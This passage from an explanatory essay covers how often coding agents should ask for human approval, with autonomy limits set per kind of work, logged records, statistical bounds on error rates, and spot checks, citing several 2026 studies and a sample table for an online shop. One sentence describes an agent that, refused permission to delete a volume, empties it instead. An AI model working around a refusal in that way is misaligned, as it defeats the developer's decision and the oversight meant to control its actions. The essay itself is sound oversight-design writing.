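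Some products ask for approval less often, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several such designs. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its whole plan and later the finished pull request. Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and asks only when an action would go beyond it. Codex's design suits coding well because each prompt marks a real change in what the agent can damage.

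*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve an action carelessly with each prompt. Reducing the number of prompts improved safety only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. The rate at which the simulated users tired was an assumption, so the result can't show how many prompts a real person can handle.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. If the developer clicks "no" when the agent asks to delete a volume, the agent may try to empty it instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate choices for rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the developer may be approving only out of fatigue.

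### Widening autonomy from the company's own records

At present, how much freedom an agent gets seems to depend heavily on who is using it. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Two people at the same company may therefore give an agent very different freedom for the same job. The team could instead agree on the limits for each kind of work. For the shop, they might start like this:

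| Work | Worst likely mistake | How to undo it | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding checkout tests | A test that checks nothing | Revert the change | Merge it once the automatic checks pass |
| Changing the price calculation | Customers pay the wrong price | Revert the change and refund them | Write and test it; a person approves the release |
| Changing the live order database | Lost orders | Restore a backup and lose the latest orders | Rehearse on a test database; a person runs the real change |
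| Emailing customers | Private details go to the wrong people | Impossible | Write a draft |

Before a team moves a kind of work to a level with fewer restrictions on the agent, it needs a record of how that work has gone. For each task, the team could log the agent's actions and questions, the reviewer's corrections and any faults that appeared after release. Attempts blocked by a permission limit are especially useful because they show what the agent would have done without the limit.

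An agent's requests for help can also show what an organisation needs to fix. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, has an agent record a reason whenever it declines to act, such as insufficient evidence or unclear authority. Frequent refusals may mean that a document is missing, a policy is unclear or the agent's limits are badly set. If the shop's agents keep stopping because they don't know which database they may use, the shop should give them a test database rather than let them guess.

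A short run of successes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent completes 30 similar tasks without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. After 300 such tasks, the upper limit is about 1%. For new checkout tests, 30 may be enough, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For the live order database, even 300 would leave too much risk, and the shop may never have that many comparable tasks. The shop would do better to make database mistakes recoverable first, and then reconsider how much the agent may do there.

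The shop could therefore begin by reviewing every new test an agent writes. After 30 tests without a serious fault, it could let the agent merge tests on its own and have a person inspect one in ten. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends that spot checks continue after an agent has gained more autonomy. The shop should return that kind of work to full review after a serious fault. It should do the same when the agent gets a new model, a new harness or wider access, since the old record may no longer apply.

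The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted something similar. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of those who answered mentioned reliability, but 59% asked for at least one of three other things: firm limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done. A company can provide much of this without waiting for a better model.
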